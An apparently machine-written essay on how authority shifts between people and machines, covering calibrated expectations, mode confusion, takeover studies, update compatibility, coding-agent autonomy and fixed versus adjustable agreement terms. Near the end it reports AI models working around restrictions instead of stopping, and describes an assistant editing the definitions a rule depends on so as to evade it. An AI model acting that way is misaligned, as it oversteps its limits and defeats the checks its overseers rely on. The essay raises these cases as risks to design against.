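| Conditions | Runs | Shifts | Actual rate | Operator expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 90 | 2 | 2% | 8% |
| Smoke | 10 | 6 | 60% | 8% |
| All | 100 | 8 | 8% | 8% |

On average, the operator's estimate of how often authority will shift is exactly right. But in smoke, where a surprise is most dangerous, they expect fewer than one shift in ten runs when there are actually six.

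Knowing the rate for each condition changes when the operator prepares for a shift. If preparing takes one minute and an unprepared shift wastes five, preparing is worthwhile when the chance of a shift is above 20%. An operator who knows only the overall rate of 8% never prepares, and the eight shifts waste 40 minutes. Preparing all 100 times would take 100 minutes. An operator who knows the rate for each condition prepares only in smoke, which takes 10 minutes, and loses another 10 to the two shifts in clear air.

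A researcher can measure expectations during the same random pauses that would test a working agreement, by asking operators how likely a shift is in the next few minutes. The Brier score, a common measure for forecasts, is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 for a shift, 0 for none), so lower is better. The operator who always answers 8% scores 0.074, while one who answers 2% in clear air and 60% in smoke scores 0.044. The second operator can't score zero, because smoke alone doesn't determine whether the link will fail.

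The researcher should also compare expected and actual rates separately for each kind of situation, which takes a lot of data. Six shifts in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ten smoky runs are therefore enough to show that an expectation of 8% is wrong, but not whether an operator who expects 40% is more accurate than one who expects 80%. Dividing the runs further, say by the thickness of the smoke, makes each estimate less certain. The operator must also be able to recognise each category before the shift.

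### When the shift comes as a surprise

In July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, was too high on its approach to San Francisco. The pilot selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle, which had been controlling the speed, into HOLD mode, in which it does not move the levers. The pilot now had authority over the speed but thought the autothrottle still had it.

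The crew wanted to fly at 137 knots, but at 200 feet, 16 seconds before impact, the aircraft was down to 118. The thrust levers moved forward only about eight seconds later, and the speed fell to 103 knots before the engines could recover it. The aircraft hit the seawall in front of the runway, and three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the crew's handling of the approach and poor monitoring of the speed. It also listed the complexity of the automation, and gaps in Boeing's documentation and the airline's training, as contributing factors.

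Mode confusion means believing that automation is in one mode when it is in another. At San Francisco, it left nobody controlling the plane's speed. At Nagoya, the pilot knew which mode was on but failed to cancel it and ended up working against the autopilot. Displaying the mode is not enough to prevent mode confusion. The 777's screen at San Francisco did show the word HOLD, but people look for a change when they have some reason to expect one.

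Drivers of automated cars face the same problem. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined the results of 129 studies in which drivers had to take over from the car. Takeovers took about 2.7 seconds on average. Drivers were slower if they were holding a device such as a phone, and faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. The faster takeovers fit the idea that expecting a shift helps, although practice could also explain them.

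An average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take. In 2017, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 people take back control of a simulated car at 70 miles per hour, with no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, during which a car at that speed travels between about 60 and 800 metres. When Christian Gold and colleagues compared warnings of five and seven seconds in 2013, drivers with less time reacted sooner but generally handled the takeover worse.

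In a 2018 test-track study, Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car that eventually failed to avoid a stationary car or a bag in its path. The researchers had explained the system's limits, and reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. A system that checks only whether drivers are watching the road would not have detected this problem.

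### How people learn where a machine fails

People usually form their expectations from experience, and some machines are much easier to learn than others. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* with an online game. Players inspected boxes on an assembly line with an AI system that labeled each box as defective or not. If they accepted the system's answer, they gained 4 cents when it was right and lost 16 when it was wrong. They could instead press a button that always gave the right answer but earned them nothing.

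Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average (80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0). Players couldn't learn to judge the boxes themselves, because the researchers had chosen the defective ones at random. They could earn money only by learning Marvin's "error boundary", the line between cases it gets right and cases it gets wrong.

With one player, Marvin failed on every small circle. The player first learned to overrule it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and learned those as a separate case. The player realised that colour didn't matter only after another mistake. Most of the wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds. In the warehouse, if the robot first loses its link in smoke near the loading dock, the operator may similarly learn to expect trouble at the dock instead of in smoke.

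Players earned more when a single rule described Marvin's failures, such as "red and square", than when there were two, such as "red and square, or small and round". They generally earned less when the boxes had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider. They could cope with a fault that appeared only some of the time, provided Marvin never failed on other boxes, but learning it took longer. When Marvin failed on 85% of the boxes that fitted the rule and 15% of the others, players chose correctly only about half the time and hardly improved.

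That last version also gave players less reason to learn. Because of occasional losses, accepting an answer outside the fault region earned an average of 1 cent instead of 4. Bansal and colleagues also excluded the worst-performing quarter of players to remove people who weren't making an effort, so the results may overstate how well ordinary users learn.

Someone who knows a machine's failures can sometimes prevent them. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a combat game in which the AI players had deliberate faults. One AI player stopped attacking when it had an odd number of marines and an enemy was in the bottom left of the map. Participants who understood this could use their own units to lure enemies out of that corner. The paper suggests that a simpler, less capable AI may make a better teammate if people can predict it. In the warehouse, an operator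 who expects the link to fail behind the steel racking could put a relay there so that authority would not have to shift.

### Updates that change the pattern

A software update can suddenly make a person's expectations of a machine wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will soon be back in hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and the doctor has learned that it is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so the doctor now trusts it for the patients it is most likely to get wrong.

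They tested this in the assembly-line game by updating Marvin halfway through 150 rounds, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. Players did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced new ones, they did worse than players whose Marvin had not improved, because they had to relearn the error boundary.

An update that makes Marvin more accurate can still wipe out nearly all of a player's earnings. Suppose a player knows the old error boundary perfectly and, out of 100 boxes, accepts 80 answers, all of them right, for 320 cents. The new version is more accurate overall but fails on 15 boxes, all among the 80 that the player trusts. If the player carries on as before, 65 of the accepted answers are right and 15 are wrong, for a total of 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents.

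Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

In the example, C is 65/80, or 81%. An update that introduces no new errors scores 100%. In a test of ordinary training, programs learned from 200 examples and were then retrained on 5,000. For predicting deaths in hospital, one type of program improved from 0.68 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the retrained version was right in only 40% of the cases that the earlier version had got right.

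Developers can reduce the problem by adding a penalty for new errors during training:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × loss on cases that the old version got right

A larger λ makes the new version more compatible but eventually less accurate. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility while losing very little accuracy, and the loss grew only as λ increased further. Where new errors are unavoidable, the developer should at least tell users which kinds of cases have changed. A working agreement could require this notice and suspend the machine's authority in those cases until users have had time to adjust.

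### Teaching people when to rely on a machine

Learning from one's own mistakes is slow, and in a fire it is dangerous. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to teach people a machine's strengths and weaknesses before they started working with it. Their software records when untrained people rely on an AI system. It then looks for groups of similar cases in which this habit leads to mistakes, and a language model describes each group. Learners study these descriptions along with advice to use or ignore the AI's answer.

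In one experiment, people had to decide whether blurred photographs taken from a car contained a traffic light. The AI was about 79% accurate overall, but its accuracy varied widely, as in the smoke example. It classified 90% of images with more than five traffic lights correctly, but only 62% of those with one to four. In the other experiment, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model.

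| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no lesson | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after the lesson | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI and on-screen advice, no lesson | 81.4% | 69.8% |

Without the lesson, people working with the AI were no better at spotting traffic lights than either was alone. The lesson raised their accuracy by about five points, which was statistically significant. It made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest this was because the AI was so much better than the people that there was less to gain from knowing when to overrule it, and because its explanations often revealed that it was unsure. Everyone, including those who had no lesson, had also seen a summary of the AI's accuracy, so the experiment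 measured only what the lesson added to that summary.

Without the lesson, advice on each question seemed to make people slower and less accurate on the multiple-choice questions, though the drop in accuracy may be due to chance. A team that wants people to expect shifts should probably train them beforehand instead of adding another message to the screen. People also have to understand the training. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to describe the AI's weak spots in their own words. Only half did so accurately, and they performed better than the rest.

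### Explanation and trust in rescue teams

A machine can also explain itself during the work. Verhagen (2026), in *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, tested this with 72 people who searched for victims with a simulated robot. One version of the robot said almost nothing, a second reported what it was doing, and a third also gave its reasons. A fourth gave most reasons only once and sent fewer messages under time pressure. Verhagen paused the task to ask participants where the robot was, what it had found and, in one of the two tasks, what it would do next.

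| Correct answers about the robot | Little need to cooperate | Strong need to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Almost silent | 18% | 56% |
| Reports its actions | 42% | 59% |
| Adds reasons | 47% | 71% |
| Adapts its messages | 44% | 69% |

Most questions had five possible answers, and people with the silent robot did no better than guessing when they had little need to cooperate. Reports alone accounted for most of the improvement in that task. When cooperation was essential, only the robot that always gave reasons was significantly better than the silent one.

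People trusted the robot less when they had to cooperate closely, even though they answered more questions about it correctly. Some of the questions differed between the two tasks, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Awareness of the robot was also associated with better team performance, but trust was not. A team that measures only trust could therefore miss gaps in people's awareness of the robot.

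In another of Verhagen's experiments, a robot advised 80 people whether to take shelter from approaching rain. Its first and third forecasts were right and its second was wrong. In teams that had to do everything jointly, the average trust rating fell from 4.14 to 3.01 out of 5 after the mistake, then recovered to 3.73. Trust followed the robot's record more closely in these teams than in teams whose members could work independently (correlations of 0.69 and 0.42). Verhagen takes this as first evidence that acting jointly helps people calibrate their trust. But participants saw only one mistake, which isn't enough to learn when to expect another, and they may have been reacting only to the latest forecast.

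Verhagen's third experiment is the most relevant because authority shifted during it. Seventy-two people supervised two firefighting agents in turn, for up to 15 minutes each. Whenever a difficult decision came up, such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a victim, the agent rated the decision's moral sensitivity from 0 to 6. One agent handed the person decisions rated above 3.5, and the other only those rated above 5. The person could always take a decision back from the agent or return it.

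The first agent handed over 71% of its decisions and the second 19%. When Verhagen asked participants what differed between the agents, only 53% identified this. Every time, the agents had displayed their rating and announced who would decide. Because the question was open-ended, others may have noticed the difference without mentioning it. Even so, announcing each shift evidently doesn't guarantee that people will learn the pattern. An agent could also give its threshold at the start and a running count, such as "I have handed you 7 of the last 10 decisions".

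Participants took more decisions back when the agent's explanation listed the possible consequences of each option than when it showed how the agent had calculated its rating. They still left most of the sensitive decisions with the more independent agent. A separate survey had suggested that people become uncomfortable with a machine making decisions rated above about 4.2, but when this agent kept a decision rated at least that high, participants stepped in only 27% of the time.

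### What experienced users of coding agents do

Coding agents, which write and run software for their users, now provide data on how people's habits change with experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses the use of Claude Code, its coding agent, mostly between late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they see a problem.

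| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy, from approving every step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead emphasizes that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the numbers, since the interruption rate almost doubled but rose by only four percentage points.

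Users may be giving more automatic approval because they have learned which tasks the agent handles well and stopped checking those, which would be calibration. They may also have become complacent and stopped checking because nothing had gone wrong lately. If they were only becoming complacent, they would probably interrupt less, so the rise in interruptions is some evidence of calibration, but there are several other explanations for it.

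A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, but under automatic approval the only way to stop it is to interrupt. Interruptions would therefore rise with automatic approval even if users were no more watchful than before. Anthropic points out that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push beginners toward approving each step. People who had bad experiences may also have given up before they became experienced users. Not every interruption catches an error. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

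The agent also hands back control on its own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A user can learn to expect this, much as the operator can learn to expect a lost link in smoke. But Anthropic couldn't tell whether the agent stopped at the right moments, and a user who relies on it to stop may not be watching when it fails to.

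We can't judge whether users are calibrated from overall rates alone, for the same reason that the operator can't learn much about smoke from the 8% figure. Two programmers might each work 100 sessions, 20 of them involving live customer data, and use automatic approval in 40. One never uses it in the 20 sessions with customer data. The other turns it on without regard to the task, so uses it in about eight of them. Their overall rates are identical, but only the first seems to have learned where a mistake would matter.

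Mirsky and colleagues similarly recommend judging trust in agents by whether people delegate, check and intervene appropriately, not by whether they approve of the agent. A company could start by comparing automatic approval across kinds of tasks. It could also plant harmless mistakes in a test project and record how many its programmers catch with and without automatic approval. Before some sessions, it could ask the programmers how likely the agent is to need help, then compare their answers with what happened for each kind of task.

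## Fixed rules or room to adjust

People can learn when to expect a shift of authority only if the rule behind it stays the same for long enough, which is a reason to fix the terms of an agreement. But the warehouse team wrote its rule before anyone knew the roof would sag, and a robot that strictly follows the rule will drive under the sagging roof. An agreement can be flexible in at least four ways, and whether the team should have left room for adjustment depends partly on which kind of flexibility is meant.

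### Four kinds of flexibility

| Kind | Example from the warehouse | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|
| Many conditions | The robot waits 60 seconds in thin smoke and 120 in thick smoke | Nobody, since the terms leave no choice |
| Open wording | The robot may enter "if the doorway is safe" | Whoever has to act on the wording |
| Renegotiation during the work | The officer and the robot lower the temperature limit from 100 °C to 80 °C | Both parties, while they can communicate |
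| Emergency exception | The robot may enter a forbidden room to get out of a firefighter's way | The party that the agreement names |

An agreement with many conditions adapts to circumstances without giving anyone discretion. Designers can test it just as they would test a single number, although people may find it harder to remember.

Whoever interprets an openly worded rule has more power than it seems. For example, if the robot decides what "safe" means, it largely decides when it may enter. The team should therefore also name someone to settle disagreements about the wording, and say what the robot should do when it can't reach that person.

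Renegotiation replaces one agreement with another, so both sides have to accept the new terms, though they don't need equal rights to propose changes. For permissions, a sensible rule is that either side may tighten a term but only the officer may loosen it. Obligations need more care. If the officer is counting on the robot to search the storeroom, the robot can't drop that duty just because doing less seems safer.

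An emergency exception leaves the term in force but excuses a breach. The right to use it should go to whoever can recognise the danger in time, and that party should report each use so that the others learn the term failed.

### Why no agreement covers every case

In economics, a complete contract specifies the consequences of every action in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can't normally write one. They can't think of every circumstance, and it takes time to write terms for the ones they do think of. They also have to leave out facts that nobody can observe, prove to a court or describe without ambiguity. Even a simple contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or peas that arrive rotten.

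Designers face the same limits when they specify what a machine should do. In the warehouse, nobody thought of the roof, nobody had time to list every kind of door, and the robot has no sensor that can detect whether a trapped person is still alive.

Parties sometimes leave a term open deliberately, which can be better than fixing it early if they expect to know more later. For example, an officer who hasn't seen the inside of the building might sensibly leave open the order in which the robot searches the rooms.

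Adding detail can even make an agreement worse. In an example Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from economics, a school pays teachers a fixed salary instead of paying them by test scores. Scores are easy to measure, but rewarding them would draw teachers' effort away from things that are hard to measure, such as creative problem-solving. Similarly, if a manufacturer trains the robot to meet the 20-second deadline for crossing a doorway, the robot may cross doorways faster but get worse at avoiding hoses.

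Law and custom fill most of the gaps in agreements between people. Suppose someone hires a worker to carry boxes across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around this one. A worker who broke it might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed. Lawyers call such an unwritten duty an implied term. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase.

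A rule such as "disturb as little as possible" wouldn't solve the problem. If the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients, the equipment matters more than the vase, unless the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that machines need to be able to work out what a community would consider wrong in a given situation and give that judgement weight when deciding what to do.

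Language models have made it much easier for machines to judge what matters. An assistant can explain why a vase matters, and why trauma patients matter more. Getting a machine to give that judgement enough weight is a separate problem, and the fines and lost jobs that restrain people don't transfer easily to software. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's models sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping. A machine that is trying to finish a task therefore shouldn't make the final decision about what its own limits mean. It can interpret the task freely, but if it is unsure whether a limit applies, it should stop and ask. Clearer wording may not be enough, because a model can understand a restriction and still look for a way around it. Important limits therefore also need a check outside the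 model.

Economists also deal with gaps in an agreement by choosing in advance who will fill them. In the theory that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe, the right to decide should go to the party whose unwritten decisions matter most to the joint result. But the officer can't use that right when the radio link is dead, so the warehouse agreement also needs a default for everything it doesn't mention, such as "back out of the doorway, stop and keep transmitting".

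### The case for fixed terms

Supporters of fixed terms first cite predictability. If the robot always waits 60 seconds, the operator and the crew can learn this once and plan around it. However, a fixed rule is predictable only to people who can observe its conditions. The officer may know the rule and still not know when the robot started counting. People are at least not surprised by changes they make themselves, which the National Academies give as a reason for letting people choose the level of automation.

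Fixed terms are also easier to verify. *An Empirical Study on Workers’ Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment* (Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues, 2023) describes an assembly job with 18 tasks, 13 of which either a worker or a robot arm can do, so there are 2¹³, or 8,192, ways to divide the work. Safety standards for such robots have assumed that the workplace stays the same after setup. Each division should therefore have its own risk assessment, according to *Adaptive Task Sharing between Humans and Collaborative Robots in a Manufacturing Environment* (Schmidbauer and Schlund, 2022). At one hour each, these assessments would take one person about four years. However, even if engineers prove that the robot always enters after 60 seconds, they haven't proved that 60 seconds is right for this building.

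Fixed terms also make responsibility clearer. After an accident, investigators can compare what happened with what the agreement required. If the parties kept changing the terms, investigators first have to establish which ones applied, though a log of changes can show them. But a fixed term can leave someone responsible for harm they foresaw and had no right to prevent, such as an operator who sees the robot driving toward a weak floor but isn't allowed to stop it. A log can't give the operator that authority.

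Finally, fixed terms protect people from having to bargain under stress. An officer with two crews inside a burning building shouldn't have to consider a robot's proposal for a new temperature limit. The officer may accept it just to clear the screen. Yet an emergency is also when the old terms are most likely to be wrong. If the team has no legitimate way to change them, people may quietly ignore them, and then nobody knows which rules still apply.

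### The case for room to adjust

The obvious argument for flexibility is that no agreement covers every case. But the person or machine allowed to depart from a rule has to recognise when a case is exceptional. Suppose the entry rule is wrong in 10 out of 1,000 cases. The robot recognises nine of these but also mistakes 5% of the ordinary cases, about 50, for exceptions.

| | Cases | Robot departs from the rule |
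|---|---|---|
| The rule is wrong | 10 | 9 |
| The rule is right | 990 | about 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | about 59 |

The robot is fairly good at telling the cases apart, but about five out of six of its departures from the rules are still mistakes. Letting it use its judgement is worthwhile only if following a bad rule does at least 5.5 times as much harm as breaking a good one. That may be true when the roof is falling in, but is unlikely for a rule about the order in which the robot searches the rooms.

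Abilities also change. Schmidbauer and Schlund point out that workers gain skills through training and may lose them through lack of practice or with age, while robots improve with new technology and become less accurate with wear. A good division of work may therefore stop being right within a year. Reviewing fixed terms every few months can account for training and wear without changes during the work. It doesn't deal with fatigue, which can change what someone can do within a single shift.

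The third argument is the burden of constant approval. If an assistant takes 300 actions a day and its user needs 10 seconds to check each one properly, the checks take 50 minutes a day. Most people will start to skim, and at two seconds per action they will spend 10 minutes and catch very little. If the assistant asks only about the 30 actions that are hardest to undo, the user can spend 20 seconds on each in the same 10 minutes.

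This is a strong argument against asking about everything, but it doesn't show that the terms have to be flexible. The user could give the assistant fixed permission for the other 270 actions, with no room for interpretation or renegotiation. Flexible terms can add to the burden, because somebody has to decide when to change them.

### Experiments on who should switch

In adaptive automation the machine changes the division of work, and in adaptable automation the person does. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues tested both in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*. Students did flight-like tasks at the same time, keeping a cursor on a target, managing fuel levels and watching for failures in an automated system. Only the cursor task could switch between manual and automatic.

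In the first experiment, software measured the electrical activity of each student's brain and switched the cursor task according to how engaged the student seemed. In the second, students pressed the space bar whenever they wanted ten seconds of automation. Each experiment also had a comparison group, whose members received the same schedule of switches as someone in the main group but could not influence it.

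This design separates the effect of having automation from the effect of having to choose it. In the second experiment, the students who could choose did worse:

| | Chose when to automate | Same schedule, no choice |
|---|---|---|
| Workload rating | 73.5 | 60.5 |
| Average error in fuel levels | 182.8 | 127.7 |

Bailey and colleagues concluded that deciding when to switch is an extra task, because students had to monitor their own performance while doing their other work. In a comparison of the main groups from the two experiments, workload was 20.3% lower when the software did the switching, but performance did not differ significantly.

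The software's timing may not have been what helped. In the first experiment, students whose own brain activity controlled the switches performed no better overall than those who got somebody else's schedule. The main benefit may have been that nobody had to think about switching, in which case a simple timetable might have worked about as well. (Students who tended to be complacent about automation did keep better track of the situation when their own brain activity controlled it.)

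The space bar was also an awkward control, because students had to press it six times to get a minute of automation. Most used automation only about 7% of the time. Students who pressed the space bar more often tracked the target less accurately. Bailey and colleagues suggest that pressing it distracted them, but students who were already struggling may have asked for more help.

These results went against the broader evidence. In 2022, the National Academies summarised Calhoun's review from the same year, *Adaptable (Not Adaptive) Automation*, which found that studies comparing the two approaches generally favoured adaptable automation on workload, performance and user preference. But Calhoun noted that such studies were few, and the National Academies called for more research on the benefits and drawbacks of each approach. The National Academies also shared Rouse's worry about operators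 who are too busy to ask for help.

A newer experiment tested a compromise in which the software suggests a change and the person decides. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 US Army aviators worked through four ten-minute sessions of tasks similar to the students'. A model estimated their workload from what they had to do at each moment. In two of the sessions, the software used a coloured switch to suggest handing over a task or taking it back, and the aviator could ignore the suggestion. In the other two, the software made the change itself. One session of each kind also displayed the workload estimate and the thresholds the software used to decide.

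The researchers stopped the simulation at intervals to ask questions about it. The aviators understood the situation better when they made the decisions. A score of 1 is perfect:

| Understanding of the situation | Aviator decides | Software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Without the workload display | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| With the workload display | 0.82 | 0.57 |

This result is less surprising than it looks, because one of the questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people are likely to remember switches they flipped themselves. Still, team members need to know which tasks have been automated. Average scores on questions about the immediate state of the system were slightly lower when the aviators decided.

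Unlike the students, the aviators did not have a clearly higher workload when they made the decisions, possibly because they only had to answer suggestions, whereas the students had to notice for themselves when they needed help. Vogl and colleagues also report higher trust when the aviators decided. The evidence is mainly the aviators' behavior, especially how much time they spent watching automated tasks, since their answers to the trust questionnaire hardly differed.

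Vogl and colleagues advise against showing the workload display all the time, because it increased workload on their combined measure. They also state that aviators could better predict what would happen next without it. However, their averages for prediction were higher with the display (0.54 and 0.72) than without it (0.36 and 0.21). A designer should therefore be cautious about removing the display based on this experiment.

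The review *Teaming with Technology* is more favourable to letting the machine switch. It finds that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. Trust develops better if users can see why the system changed something and can quickly overrule it, but may suffer if the system switches at bad moments or without explanation. In both the review and the aviation experiment, the more successful designs have the machine help detect when a change is needed and let the person stop the change.

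### Factory workers who chose their tasks

Earlier studies had found that people were often happier when a robot assigned the work, but the participants were mostly students in a laboratory, who have little at stake in how a job is divided. Schmidbauer and colleagues therefore asked 25 employees of an Austrian electronics manufacturer to assemble a timing relay with a robot arm. All of them tried two arrangements. In one, they dragged tasks on a screen to themselves or to the robot before starting. In the other, the robot did every task it could, which left four for the worker.

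Eighteen of the 25 participants preferred to choose. They felt more competent and more in control when they chose, and were more satisfied with how the work was divided. But they were no more satisfied with how the work went or with the result, and they rated their collaboration with the robot better under the fixed arrangement. Choosing did not increase their overall workload, though the work was physically harder because they did more of it themselves.

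The workers also disagreed about which tasks they wanted. Before starting, they ranked all 18 by preference, and the rankings had little in common, so any fixed division would have disappointed many of them. The rankings didn't always match their later choices, so a designer who relied only on a survey would have got some tasks wrong. Placing a circuit board in the test fixture ranked among the tasks people wanted to keep, but most gave it to the robot. In general, they kept the checking and comparing and handed over the lifting and placing.

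The study doesn't show that choice alone made the difference, because the two arrangements also differed in how much work the person did. Some workers may have preferred to do more. A comparison group like the one Bailey and colleagues used, in which each worker gets a division of work that another worker chose, would separate the two explanations. The workers also had no targets for speed or quality, and none had used such a robot before. When workers could choose, five of their mistakes required somebody to intervene, compared with one under the fixed arrangement.

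In an online experiment with 151 people, which Schmidbauer and Schlund describe, people were also more satisfied with the division of work when they made it themselves. In this experiment, they were more satisfied with the result too. Together, the two studies give good reason to offer people a choice before each round of work, but they provide much less evidence about letting people change the division halfway through.

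### When authority switches back and forth

A team that lets software shift authority during the work has to prevent it from shifting too often. Suppose the machine takes over a task when the operator's workload rises above 70 and returns it when workload falls below 70. The operator has the task at first, and six readings arrive ten seconds apart:

| Workload | One threshold at 70 | Thresholds at 75 and 60 |
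|---|---|---|
| 68 | Operator | Operator |
| 72 | Machine | Operator |
| 69 | Operator | Operator |
| 71 | Machine | Operator |
| 68 | Operator | Operator |
| 73 | Machine | Operator |

With one threshold, authority passes between the operator and the machine five times in 50 seconds, although the workload hardly changes. If the operator needs four seconds to register each change, they spend 20 of those 50 seconds working out who is doing what. If the system asked for consent to each change, the operator would also have five questions to answer in that time.

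With separate thresholds, the machine takes over only above 75 and gives the task back only below 60. None of the readings crosses either threshold, so nothing changes. Engineers call this hysteresis, and household thermostats use it to avoid constantly turning the heating on and off. The software in the aviators' experiment also had separate upper and lower limits.

Averaging the readings is a less reliable remedy. The averages of three consecutive readings are 69.7, 70.7, 69.3 and 70.7, so authority would still change three times with a single threshold at 70.

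A wide gap has disadvantages too. An operator whose workload stays at 74 never gets help. If the machine takes over after one reading of 76, it keeps the task even after the workload has fallen to 61 and the operator has time for it. If the operator needed help here, thresholds of 71 and 66 would have worked better, because the machine would have taken over at the second reading and kept the task. The gap should be a little wider than the usual fluctuation in the readings, which a team can measure during practice.

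### A fixed core with adjustable terms

Many designs combine the two approaches by fixing a few terms and letting people or software adjust the rest. The naval command system fixed upper and lower bounds on automation. In the Austrian factory, five of the 18 tasks had a permanent owner and the worker could assign the other 13. Schmidbauer and Schlund keep the fixed part as small as possible by assigning a task permanently to the worker only if the robot can't do it, and to the robot only if doing it would harm the worker. In another assembly job, the robot always joins the screws to the transistors because the work forces a person's hand into a bad position.

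"Plays", the prepared plans that NASA's dispatchers used, can also combine fixed and adjustable parts. According to the National Academies, a supervisor delegating a play can narrow the options or leave the choice to whoever carries it out. Studies found that plays reduced workload even in situations they weren't designed for. However, the National Academies noted in 2022 that nobody had yet combined plays with more advanced AI.

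A fixed core can make verification manageable. If engineers can show that the robot arm moves slowly enough to be safe in all 8,192 divisions of the assembly job, they don't have to examine each one separately. If they can't, the factory could offer workers five approved divisions and assess only those. An earlier version of the software let workers choose from a few prepared divisions, which made switching quick, but the researchers replaced it because it restricted the workers too much.

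Vogl and colleagues recommend consent as the normal rule in the cockpit and forced takeover only in emergencies, such as an imminent collision. After a forced takeover, the system should explain why it acted and give the pilot a quick way to take back control. The National Academies credit the collision-avoidance system on combat aircraft with saving several lives but warn that it may make pilots complacent.

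A term belongs in the core if breaking it could do irreversible harm, or if people who can't take part in a renegotiation depend on it. In the warehouse, the 100 °C limit and the officer's right to order the robot out should be fixed. The waiting time can vary, say between 30 and 120 seconds, provided the officer announces each change and the robot confirms it. For the diary, the core might be that the assistant never cancels a meeting its owner has marked as important, while the hours for routine appointments can change from week to week.

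A machine can get around a rule in the core if it can change the definitions the rule depends on. If the assistant may also edit the "important" label, it can remove the label and then cancel the meeting without breaking the rule. The same problem arises if the robot may recalibrate its own temperature sensor. The team therefore has to keep these definitions fixed too, or let only a person change them.

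Offering more choices doesn't always help, even for harmless terms. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much information an automated system gave them about itself. More information helped people use the automation accurately, but letting them choose the amount worked no better than fixing it. A term is worth making adjustable if the person is likely to know something the designer didn't, such as how tired they are or which jobs they like.

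The team should review each use of an emergency exception. If the robot enters a forbidden room to get out of a firefighter's way, the team should check whether the danger was real and whether a better route existed. If this happens in three searches out of ten, it is no longer exceptional, and the team should add an ordinary term to the agreement to cover it.
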